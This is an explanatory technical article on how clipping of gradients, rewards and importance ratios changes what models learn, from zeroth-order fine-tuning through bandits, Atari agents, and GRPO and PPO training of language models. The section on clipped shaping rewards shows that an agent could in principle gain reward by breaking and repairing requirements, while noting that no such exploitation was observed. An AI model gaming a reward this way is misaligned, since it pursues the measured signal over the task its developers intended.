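In *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026) found that per-example clipping can improve a language model's accuracy while making its loss worse. They studied zeroth-order fine-tuning, which saves memory by avoiding backpropagation. This method shifts the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction to estimate the slope of each example's loss. The average slope determines the step along that direction. Clipping limits each example's slope to between −λ and λ before averaging.

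Averaged over random directions, this multiplies an example's gradient, of length G, by

2Φ(λ/G) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below x. An example with G = λ contributes an average gradient of length 0.68λ. One with a gradient ten times as long contributes only 0.80λ, so with tight clipping all examples count almost equally.

Gollapudi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 355-million-parameter language model, on four classification tasks. In one of them, SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Test accuracy averaged 80.9% without clipping and between 82.6% and 83.0% with thresholds from 5 to 100. But test loss was also higher with clipping, at 0.70 with a threshold of 10 and 0.45 without clipping. Accuracy and loss were both higher with clipping on the training data too. Tightening the threshold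 further raised the training loss again, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Clipping in effect changed the objective by weakening cross-entropy's heavy penalty on confident mistakes. The clipped models became overconfident. On SNLI, clipping with a threshold of 10 raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2 to 14 percentage points.

Gollapudi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of a training set of 1,536 SNLI examples. They picked out another 15% that kept their original labels but that clipping had affected especially often. They then trained new models with and without these groups to find out which examples mattered. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

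| Training data | No clipping | Per-example clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining 75% | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| With the often-clipped examples | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| With the mislabelled examples | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| With both | 77.6 | 79.4 |

Clipping protected accuracy mainly when the data included mislabelled examples. The effect of the often-clipped examples on accuracy is less certain, because differences of about one point are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs in the other SNLI tests. Their effect on confidence was clearer. When unclipped training left them out, the share of predictions with more than 93% confidence rose from about 23% to over 53%. Many of these examples were ambiguous, and training on them had kept the model from becoming overconfident.

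The accuracy gain largely disappeared with batch clipping or ordinary backpropagation. Batch clipping in zeroth-order training reached at most 81.1% on SNLI. With ordinary backpropagation, the best single runs reached 87.8% without clipping, 88.2% with per-example clipping and 88.6% with batch clipping. Gollapudi and colleagues note that clipping also allows much higher learning rates in zeroth-order training, so the changed weighting of examples may not explain the whole gain.

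### Rare examples in pretraining

Batch clipping scales down the gradients of all examples in a batch by the same factor, so a rare example loses weight relative to the rest of the data only if it noticeably increases the norm of its batch's gradient.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 sequences, the clipping threshold is 1, and the common sequences produce an average gradient of length 0.5. A rare sequence has a gradient of length 10 at right angles to that average. It adds a component of only 0.01 to the batch gradient, so batch clipping does nothing. Per-example clipping at 1 would have cut the rare gradient to a tenth of its length. Batch clipping would act only if the rare gradient were longer than about 870.

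Even when nearly every batch's gradient exceeds the threshold, as in the small bilingual models, a rare sequence hardly changes how much clipping shrinks the gradient of its batch. In a run like OPEN-1B, with clipping on 0.16% of steps, a fact that appears in ten batches would have about a 1.6% chance of being in at least one clipped batch, unless the fact itself caused the clipping.

Clipping can reduce the contribution of rare examples more when similar ones arrive in the same batch. If 100 of the 1,000 sequences in a batch are in a rare language and their gradients of length 10 all point the same way, they add a component of length 1 to the batch gradient. Clipping then shortens the whole batch gradient by about 11%. The common examples in that batch are scaled down by the same proportion, but they also appear in many other batches, while the rare language may appear mostly in batches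 like this one.

Clipping rules that act on part of a gradient could reduce the influence of rare material more selectively. Spectral clipping, for example, lowers the large singular values that Yukhimchuk and colleagues traced to very improbable tokens, whether those tokens are errors or parts of rare facts.

None of the studies above measured whether clipping makes a pretrained model learn less about rare facts or languages. A researcher could test this by adding invented facts to the training text, such as the birthplaces of fictional people. Each fact would appear in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 documents, and the data would also include several languages in very different amounts.

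Two runs would continue from the same checkpoint, with the same optimiser and the same data in the same order. One would use ordinary batch clipping. The other would apply the same shrinking factors at randomly chosen steps, so the shrinking would not depend on the batch's content. Starting after the unstable early phase would reduce the risk that an unclipped spike ruins the second run.

If clipping weakens the training signal from rare material, the first run should recall fewer of the rare facts and have a higher loss on the rare languages. The difference should grow as batches get smaller. Logging the shrinking factor for every batch that contained an invented fact would show whether the model failed to learn the facts whose gradients clipping had shrunk most.

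## What does truncating rewards do to the policy that is learned?

Capping rewards at a fixed level c gives training a different objective. The policy gradient becomes

E[min(r, c) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

The policy gradient computed from capped rewards is the gradient of the expected capped reward, whereas a clipped gradient need not be the gradient of any loss. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest expected capped reward, which may not be the policy with the highest expected reward.

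Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 30 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. B is better on average, by 1.5 to 1. If rewards are capped at c, where c is between 1 and 30, B's average falls to 0.05c, so any cap below 20 makes A look better. A cap of 10, for example, reduces B's average to 0.5. A policy trained with such a cap learns to choose A every time and gets a third less reward on average than it would by choosing B.

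### A threshold that rises with the number of draws

A bandit learner has to estimate both averages as it chooses. Its regret is the expected reward from always taking the better action minus the expected reward from its own choices. If a fixed cap leads it to settle on A, its regret grows by 0.5 per choice and reaches about 500,000 after a million choices.

Bubeck and colleagues avoid this with a method called Robust UCB. It estimates each action's mean with a robust estimator, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest total. With truncated means, after t choices, the s-th draw of an action counts as 0 if its size exceeds

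σ (s / (2 log t))^(1/α)

and the bonus for an action with s draws is

4σ (2 log t / s)^((α−1)/α)

In the example, B's average squared payment is 45, so σ is 6.7 with α = 2. After a million choices, the threshold passes 30 at about the 553rd draw of B. If the learner has tried B only 553 times by then, it has discarded every payment of 30 and estimates B's mean as 0. But it tries B again because B's bonus is about 6.0, while A, with nearly a million draws, has an estimate of 1 and a bonus of 0.14. With 10,000 draws of B, the estimate averages 1.42, and it approaches 1.5 as the discarded early draws become a smaller share of the total.

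The rising threshold preserves the original objective because the truncation bias falls to zero, and the bonus keeps the policy from abandoning an action whose estimate is still too low. For the two actions, regret after a million choices is guaranteed to be at most about 39,800.

With finite variance, regret grows logarithmically with the number of choices made, n, as with bounded rewards. It remains logarithmic for any α above 1, but grows faster as the gap Δ between the actions' means shrinks, in proportion to 1/Δ^(1/(α−1)). If the gap can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case regret grows like n^(1/α), up to logarithmic factors. The table omits constants.

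| α | Effect on regret of halving the gap | Worst-case scale after a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times as large | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 times as large | 10,000 |
| 1.2 | 32 times as large | 100,000 |

Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on these powers. Their hardest cases resemble action B. For example, one action gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.04, another gives 5 with probability 0.02, and both otherwise give 0. A learner can tell them apart only after seeing enough of the rare rewards.

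Truncation depends on each payment's distance from zero, so adding 1,000 to every payment would raise the regret bound by a factor of about 22,000, even though B would still be better by 0.5. Median-of-means avoids this because its guarantee depends on the spread around the mean.

### Decisions that affect later states

In a Markov decision process, an action also affects which state comes next, so the learner must estimate the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. Zhuang and Sui adapted two standard algorithms to heavy-tailed rewards. For S states, A actions and T steps, their Heavy-UCRL2 has regret of order

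D S √(AT) + (SAT)^(1/α)

up to logarithmic factors. D is the diameter, the longest expected time that an efficient policy needs to get from one state to another. The first term comes from learning the transitions and the second from learning the rewards. When α is below 2, the second eventually dominates, so learning the rewards becomes the harder part. With bounded rewards, learning the transitions is harder.

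Heavy-UCRL2 can use either truncated means or median-of-means. Heavy-Q-Learning, from the same paper, uses truncation because it updates its estimates one reward at a time, whereas median-of-means would have to recompute its estimate from the whole history at every step. The truncation threshold for each state and action rises with the number of visits.

Zhuang and Sui also tested a neural-network version on MountainCar, a control task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They added symmetric noise with tail index 1.1 to the rewards. The rising threshold outperformed both unclipped training and the best fixed range, −5 to 5. But the extreme rewards in this test were all noise, so it does not show how the methods compare when extreme rewards are genuine and favour one action, as B's do.

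The two algorithms with proven regret bounds assume that each action's rewards keep the same distribution. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, also allow an adversary to change the distribution between episodes. Their algorithm minimises losses instead of maximising rewards. It discards any loss larger than

λ = Cσ (t x)^(1/α)

where C is a constant, t counts episodes, and x is the probability that the current policy reaches the state and takes the action. The product t · x is roughly the number of visits if the policy changes slowly, so rarely tried actions have lower thresholds.

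Putting this threshold into the usual bias bound, σ^α/λ^(α−1), gives

C^(1−α) σ (t x)^(−(α−1)/α)

The algorithm subtracts exactly this amount from the estimated loss, so truncation cannot make an action look worse than it is on average. When the transition probabilities are known, regret grows like T^(1/α) against an adversary and logarithmically when the distributions are fixed, where T is now the number of episodes. The algorithm achieves both rates without being told in advance which case applies.

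The methods in both papers need the tail index α in advance, and the method of Chen, Liu and colleagues also needs σ. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) analyses a median-of-means method for bandits whose moment bound is unknown.

### Measurement errors and rare true rewards

All these guarantees concern the average measured reward. Suppose B is really worth 0, but a faulty sensor reports 30 in 5% of cases. A is now the better action, and with any cap below 20 the learner correctly ranks it above B. If the threshold rises with the number of draws, however, the learner eventually counts the reports of 30 in full and chooses B.

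The measured rewards have the same distribution in both cases, so an algorithm that receives only these rewards must behave the same way in both, however much data it collects. Estimating the tail index does not help, because the tails are identical. Choosing a fixed cap means assuming that the excess above the cap is worthless, while choosing a rising threshold means assuming that it is real.

The reward data alone can't distinguish the two cases. If the sensor's errors are random, measuring the same outcome again would return 30 only 5% of the time, whereas a true payment would return 30 again. Detecting an error that recurs whenever the same outcome is measured requires a different check, such as having a person inspect some of the highest-scoring outcomes.

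### Reward clipping in Atari agents

Deep reinforcement learning adopted a fixed cap for a different reason. Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained DQN, an agent that learned to play many Atari games with a single set of training settings. The games' scores vary widely in scale, so the team clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which kept the updates at a similar size across games.

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, objected that clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 changes the objective. In most of the Atari games, non-zero rewards lie outside this range, so an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than its total score. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but after clipping it is worth no more than eating a pellet.

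Their alternative, Pop-Art, normalises the targets that the network learns to predict. A target Y is the latest reward plus the estimated value of what follows. Pop-Art keeps running estimates of the targets' mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trains the network on

(Y − μ) / σ

Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art also rescales the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. Subtracting μ from every target and dividing by σ does not change which action has the higher average. If a learner tries A and B equally often, then μ is 1.25 and σ is 4.6, so B's normalised average is still 0.11 higher than A's.

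Pop-Art also limits extreme targets. It updates μ and σ with each new target before training on that target, so no normalised target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, where β is the weight of the newest target in the running estimates. With β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100. A reward of 30 in the example has a normalised size of 6.2, so the limit does not affect it.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the methods on 57 games, using an improved version of DQN. They measured the median gradient norm for each game. The range covering 95% of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude with unclipped rewards, almost four with clipped rewards and less than two with Pop-Art. Pop-Art therefore made gradient sizes more uniform across games than clipping did, without capping the rewards.

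The Pop-Art agent also behaved differently from the agent trained on clipped rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that one reason is the agents' short planning horizon of about a dozen seconds. The Pop-Art agent pursued the true score more faithfully within that horizon, but clipping happened to produce a better long-term strategy.

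Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that counting rewards regardless of size suits the design of many Atari games. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) warns that doing so in other tasks can lead to poor policies. Good Atari scores are therefore weak evidence that reward clipping is harmless elsewhere.

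Simply removing the clipping doesn't work well either. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), agents trained on all the games at once with neither clipping nor Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half of them. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a similar failure on Catch, a much simpler game. When all rewards were multiplied by 1,000, a standard agent scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. When they were divided by 1,000, both versions stayed near random play.

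### Clipped shaping rewards

Clipping can also remove a guarantee that depends on rewards cancelling exactly. A shaping reward is an extra reward for progress before a task is finished. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give language-model agents a shaping reward at each step. They measure progress with a potential Φ between 0 and 1, which counts the requirements met so far and gives less weight to those that depend on an unrepaired mistake. The reward at step t is

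ρ · clip(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁, κ)

where ρ sets the scale and the clip limits the change to between −κ and κ. With κ = 1, the clip does nothing. The changes then add up to the final potential times ρ, however the agent got there, so it cannot gain by undoing progress and repeating it. Cancellation of this kind underlies the classical result that such shaping, under suitable conditions, leaves the best policy unchanged.

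Most of their runs used κ = 0.3. One of their examples starts with all four requirements met, so the potential is 1. The agent breaks a requirement that two others depend on, repairs the mistake, and then meets the requirement again. The table gives the rewards with ρ = 1.

| Step | Potential afterwards | Unclipped reward | Clipped at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the requirement | 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.30 |
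| Repair the mistake | 0.75 | +0.37 | +0.30 |
| Meet the requirement again | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.25 |

The agent ends where it began but has earned 0.25, because clipping removed more from the large loss than from the smaller gains. In principle, it could earn more by making mistakes and repairing them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that clipping, discounting and group normalisation can each break the exact cancellation, so they do not claim that their reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

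This does not show that their agents exploited the clipping. Training also kept the ordinary reward for completing the task, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 96.9% of unseen household tasks, compared with 86.9% when trained the same way without shaping.

### Bounded rewards and group normalisation

Many rewards for language models are bounded. A rule-based checker typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In some of Chen, Zhang and colleagues' shopping experiments, an exactly correct purchase earns 10 and anything else earns 0, apart from small penalties for invalid actions. Capping a reward that has only two values, one of them 0, just rescales it, so the best policy stays the same. But the raw score of a learned reward model is often unbounded.

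Bounded rewards can still produce large advantages. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small when success is rare. If one answer in a group of G succeeds, its advantage is

√(G − 1)

This is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. No answer in a group of the same size can have a larger advantage, however large its reward. Group normalisation therefore caps the advantage, and like a fixed cap it can reverse a ranking.

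Suppose a group contains eight tries of action A and eight of action B. The table shows the average advantage after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

| Payments of 30 in the group | Probability | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One | 28% | −0.19 | +0.19 |
| Two or more | 6% | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Average over all groups | | +0.59 | −0.59 |

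Training would move towards A, although B has the higher average reward. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives B an average advantage of +0.25 and A −0.25, which is the right order. Dividing reverses the order because a reward of 30 raises the standard deviation of its own group, which shrinks that reward's advantage. Pop-Art largely avoids this because its standard deviation comes from many earlier targets.

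When rewards are 0 or 1, the reversal cannot happen between answers to the same prompt, because for any given number of successes in the group, the action with the higher success rate has more successes per try on average.

The division does change how much weight each prompt gets. In very large groups, it multiplies the gradient of a prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a prompt with a 1% success rate has about five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. In groups of 16, it has only about twice the weight, because most groups for the harder prompt contain no success and so produce no gradient.

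In practice, this change may have little effect on average performance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite published results for GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. Success rates with and without the division differed by less than three percentage points on household and shopping tasks, which is within the reported uncertainty. Those averages do not show whether the division changed which tasks the agents learned to complete.

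## What bias does ratio clipping introduce in reinforcement learning of language models?

Ratio clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value in the policy that generated the data. The limit acts mostly on improbable tokens, and at the usual settings it makes the model's answers less varied. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that clipping stabilises training mainly by limiting how far the policy moves. Clipping also reduces variance, an effect that robust statistics explains.

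### Why importance ratios have heavy tails

Importance ratios move away from 1 when training makes several updates on one set of answers. They also do so in asynchronous training, where generation runs in parallel with training and the answers may come from a policy many updates old. Even with identical parameters, the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities.

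Write ρ for the importance ratio of one token. The correct weight for a whole answer of T tokens is the product

w = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T

A 1,000-token answer has a weight of about 21,000 if every token's ratio is 1.01, and 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99.

Real ratios vary above and below 1. The table assumes that each token's log-ratio is an independent Gaussian draw with a standard deviation of 0.05, centred so that the average ratio is 1.

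| Tokens in the answer | Median weight | Answers with a weight above 1 | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 40% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 21% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Every moment of these weights is finite, so their tail index is not below 2. But at 10,000 tokens their variance is about 72 billion, which is too large for the weights to be useful.

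Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of answers when all weights are equal. If seven answers have a weight of 1 and an eighth has a weight of 20, the effective sample size is about 1.8, so the gradient is about as noisy as an average of two answers.

A single token can also have an extreme ratio. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, trace many such ratios to tokens to which the training software assigns a probability near zero. In their model, the typical difference between the two programs' probabilities is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the token's probability. If the difference is 0.005 at q = 0.5, a relative error of 1%, then it is 0.0001 at q = 0.0001, a relative error of 100%.

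### Which tokens lose their gradient

For each token with advantage A, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. GRPO uses the same expression and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. When the clipped term is the smaller one, it is a constant, so its slope is zero and the token contributes no gradient. Otherwise the gradient is

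ρ · A · ∇ log π_θ

Clipping removes a token's gradient if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8. In both cases the update would have moved the ratio farther from 1. Clipping does not block updates that move the ratio back towards 1.

Truncated importance sampling replaces the factor ρ in the gradient with min(ρ, c), so every token keeps some gradient. Masking drops any token whose ratio is outside a chosen range, regardless of its advantage. The table gives the factor that multiplies A · ∇ log π_θ for ε = 0.2, c = 8 and a mask that keeps ratios from 0.8 to 1.2.

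| Ratio ρ | No clipping | PPO, positive advantage | PPO, negative advantage | Truncated | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8 | 0 |

Norm clipping shortens a large gradient, whereas PPO's ratio clipping removes it. PPO does not limit large ratios for tokens with negative advantages, so such a token with a ratio of 100 keeps its full weight. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds an upper limit for this case.

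According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 apply ratio clipping to each token separately. Ling-2.6 uses GSPO, which clips whole answers based on the geometric mean of their token ratios. Token-level clipping can miss gradual drift. In a 1,000-token answer where every ratio is 1.01, no token reaches the limit, yet the answer has become 21,000 times as likely. EPIC instead checks the combined ratio of all the tokens up to each position. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on old data scored 6.5 percentage points higher on mathematics benchmarks with EPIC than with GSPO.

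### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) linked ratio clipping to robust statistics in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*. They trained small networks on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for robot control. They measured heavy tails with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It reveals extreme values but does not give a tail index.

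On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, but the gradients were already heavy-tailed because of the advantages, mainly the negative ones. On later updates with the same data, the gradients became more heavy-tailed as the policy moved away from the one that had generated the data. Dividing each gradient by its ratio removed this increase.

The policies in these tasks choose actions from a Gaussian distribution, for which Garg and colleagues give an exact tail index. If the standard deviation of the actions grows from σ₂ to σ₁ while the mean stays the same, the ratio has tail index

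α = σ₁² / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

An increase of 10% gives α = 5.8. An increase of more than 41% gives α below 2, so the ratio has infinite variance. A language model samples from a finite vocabulary, so its token ratios are always bounded, though the bound can be very large.

Garg and colleagues then removed three clipping rules from PPO: ratio clipping, gradient clipping, and a similar limit on the loss of the network that predicts future rewards. They replaced these with median-of-means, using the geometric median because gradients are vectors. On seven of the eight tasks, this method did much better than PPO without clipping and nearly as well as standard PPO.

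The learning rate was low enough that even unclipped PPO stayed close to the policy that had generated the data. The experiment therefore shows that a robust average can replace clipping to control variance when something else already limits how far the policy moves.

### Reducing variance and limiting movement

Limiting how far the policy moves matters because PPO's objective is accurate only near the old policy. It corrects for the change in each token's probability, but not for the change in the probability of the text before that token. An update that improves the objective on the old policy's data can therefore lower the reward if it moves the policy too far. More data would not fix this, because the error is in the objective, not in the estimate of its gradient. Robust estimation theory covers the variance of that estimate and gives no limit on how far the policy can safely move.

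Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the error from movement. If L is the improvement predicted from the old data, the true improvement is at least

L − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

where ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. D is the largest total variation distance at any position, meaning half the sum of the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities. For 1,000 tokens and D = 0.01, the subtracted term is about 200ξ, although no policy can improve by more than 2ξ. The bound explains why movement matters for long answers, but it is too loose to determine a clipping limit.

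Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separated the two effects by removing the clipping rule, the factor ρ in the gradient, or both. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, where the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and made two updates per set of answers.

| Factor ρ in the gradient | Clipping rule | Training |
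|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stable |
| No | Yes | Stable, slightly slower improvement |
| Yes | No | Unstable |
| No | No | Unstable |

In the last row, the factor ρ is absent, so an extreme ratio can no longer enlarge a gradient and add variance. Training still became unstable, which suggests that clipping had been stabilising it by limiting how far the policy moved. The one exception was Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation and stayed stable without clipping for 300 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates.

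They also made only one update per set of answers, so every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping never acted. Over 800 steps, GRPO improved and then collapsed. Extreme ratios cannot explain the collapse, and neither can extreme advantages, because no advantage can exceed 2.6 with eight answers per group.

A rule that does not use ratios prevented the collapse. It drops every answer whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. Dropping the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so it mattered which answers the rule removed.

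Variance matters more when the data are older. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers from a policy 10 updates old, truncating whole-answer weights at 8. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the distance between the two policies jumped and accuracy fell. Of the clipping and masking rules they tried, this truncation delayed the collapse longest but did not prevent it.

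Their remedy lowers the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size and subtracts a variance-minimising baseline. With these changes, the model reached 71.6% on MATH-500, compared with 72.0% for synchronous training, and used 31% fewer GPU-hours. This suggests that variance matters, but the lower learning rate may also have helped by reducing how far the policy moves.

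### The cost to improbable tokens

Ratio limits affect tokens differently depending on their original probability. A token with an original probability of 0.9 cannot have a ratio above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the upper limit of 1.2 never affects it. That limit can affect only tokens whose original probability was below about 0.83.

Qi and colleagues compare two changes in a token's probability, of which only the smaller exceeds the clipping limit. When the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio of new to old probability is 100, far beyond the limit, though the token has gained less than 0.01. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the limit. In their training runs, most clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster when they removed the upper and lower limits for tokens with a probability below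 0.1.

Truncated importance sampling also discounts improbable tokens. Let μ be a token's probability under the policy that generated the data and π its probability under the current one. Weighting by min(π/μ, c) makes the token count, on average, as if its current probability were

min(π, cμ)

For the token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, truncation at c = 8 gives a weight of 0.0008, which is 8% of the correct 0.01. A token whose original probability was above 1/8 always keeps its full weight, because its ratio can't reach 8.

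Qi and colleagues tested token-level truncation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already sometimes solve, so stable training should have approached 100% accuracy. Without a limit on policy movement, training collapsed both with and without truncation, but sooner with it. They suggest that it collapsed sooner because improbable tokens lost weight, though they did not test this separately. Huang and colleagues found truncation more helpful, possibly because they truncated the weight of the whole answer, which shrinks all its tokens' gradients by the same factor.

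Few updates seem to need blocking. In the same test, Qi and colleagues removed only updates with a negative advantage where the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates, but removing them was enough to keep training stable. PPO's lower limit would block all of them too, because a token whose probability falls by 0.5 must have a ratio of at most 0.5. But it would also block many harmless updates to rare tokens.

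Zhang and colleagues found a similar danger in penalising answers the model considers likely. Training collapsed when their rule dropped likely answers with positive advantages but kept likely answers with negative advantages. A wrong answer's negative advantage applies to all its tokens, so it also penalises correct steps the model had already learned.

Zhao and colleagues propose a limit on the log-ratio that grows roughly with the square root of entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, so the limit is about 3.5 times as wide in the first case. The limit therefore allows larger changes where the model is uncertain and removes more of the numerical noise where it is confident.

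They tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, with a 30-billion-parameter model. Asynchronous GRPO scored 28.9, a mask with a fixed range scored 32.5, and the entropy-based mask scored 37.3. Synchronous GRPO scored 38.6. Which tokens lose their gradient can therefore greatly affect what a model learns in a fixed amount of training.

### Effects on entropy

Clipping at the lower limit increases the variety of a model's answers, while clipping at the upper limit reduces it. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simplified policy in which one token at each position has nearly all the probability. Language models often come close to this. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before reinforcement learning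 and at 92% after 360 steps.

When one token has most of the probability, most tokens that reach either clipping limit are improbable. The upper limit lowers entropy by stopping these tokens from becoming more likely, while the lower limit raises entropy by stopping them from becoming even less likely.

Park and colleagues isolated these effects with random rewards. An advantage that is independent of the answer has no average effect on entropy, to a first approximation, so any steady change must come from clipping. With both clipping limits at the usual distance of 0.2, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. It stayed roughly constant in a network with random initial weights, where all tokens are about equally likely.

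They also copied a model partway through training with real rewards and repeated the same AdamW update with different clipping limits. The lower limit alone raised average entropy by 0.0005, and the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016. With both, entropy was 0.0009 lower than without clipping. The difference per update is small but can accumulate over hundreds of updates.

The table shows how this affects performance in longer runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. Scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs, after about 200 steps.

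| Limits | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper limit left average accuracy almost unchanged but increased the share of problems the model solved at least once. These runs did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, which may be why they stayed stable without an upper limit. A common compromise is to raise the upper limit slightly. For example, Qi and colleagues use an upper limit of 1.28 and a lower limit of 0.8.

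### Random rewards and the dispute over clipping

Some models become better at mathematics even when their rewards are random. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) review the explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Shao and colleagues (2025) found large gains for Qwen-Math models and attributed them to the upper clipping limit. A limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio lets a token with probability 0.5 rise by 0.1, but one with probability 0.001 by only 0.0002. Clipping could therefore strengthen answers that the model already favours, which are often correct. Wu and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had memorised benchmark problems, and Oertell and colleagues (2025) attributed the gains to flaws in the evaluation.

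Chen and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the accuracy gains from random rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coin flip as the reward for each answer. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy sometimes declined with clipping and often improved without it, so the gains do not require clipping.

They also calculate that the unclipped training signal is at least 17 times as large as the upper limit's correction to it. This argument is weaker because, with random rewards, the unclipped signal is mostly noise that cancels over time, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up. A bias one-seventeenth as large as the noise could match the accumulated noise after about 290 updates.

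Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, yet accuracy could improve in both cases. This counts against Park and colleagues' suggestion that lower entropy may explain why reasoning improves under random rewards. Clipping still mattered for stability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained without it improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150.

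Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards mislead them less. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the signal lost to random rewards averages n(G − n)/G. For a group of 16, this is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The formula can explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why these models improve.

### Whether the bias lasts

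In an idealised case, ratio clipping does not change where training settles. Suppose the gradient of the expected reward is zero at the current policy, and the program computes it exactly from fresh data. Every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing, the update is zero and the ratios stay at 1. A fixed cap on rewards, by contrast, can make a different policy optimal.

Real updates are noisy, so they move ratios away from 1 even at such a point. The experiments with random rewards show that the effects of clipping do not then cancel. Old data and mismatched software also move ratios away from 1.

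The evidence so far suggests that clipping affects the variety of a model's answers more than their accuracy. The rule that drops likely answers discards very different data from GRPO's clipping, yet Zhang and colleagues report similar average scores for the two on mathematics benchmarks (26.0 and 25.5 for one model, 34.0 and 33.0 for another). Removing the upper limit also hardly changed average accuracy, but the model could solve a wider range of problems. None of these studies found that ratio clipping made a model pursue something other than the measured reward.

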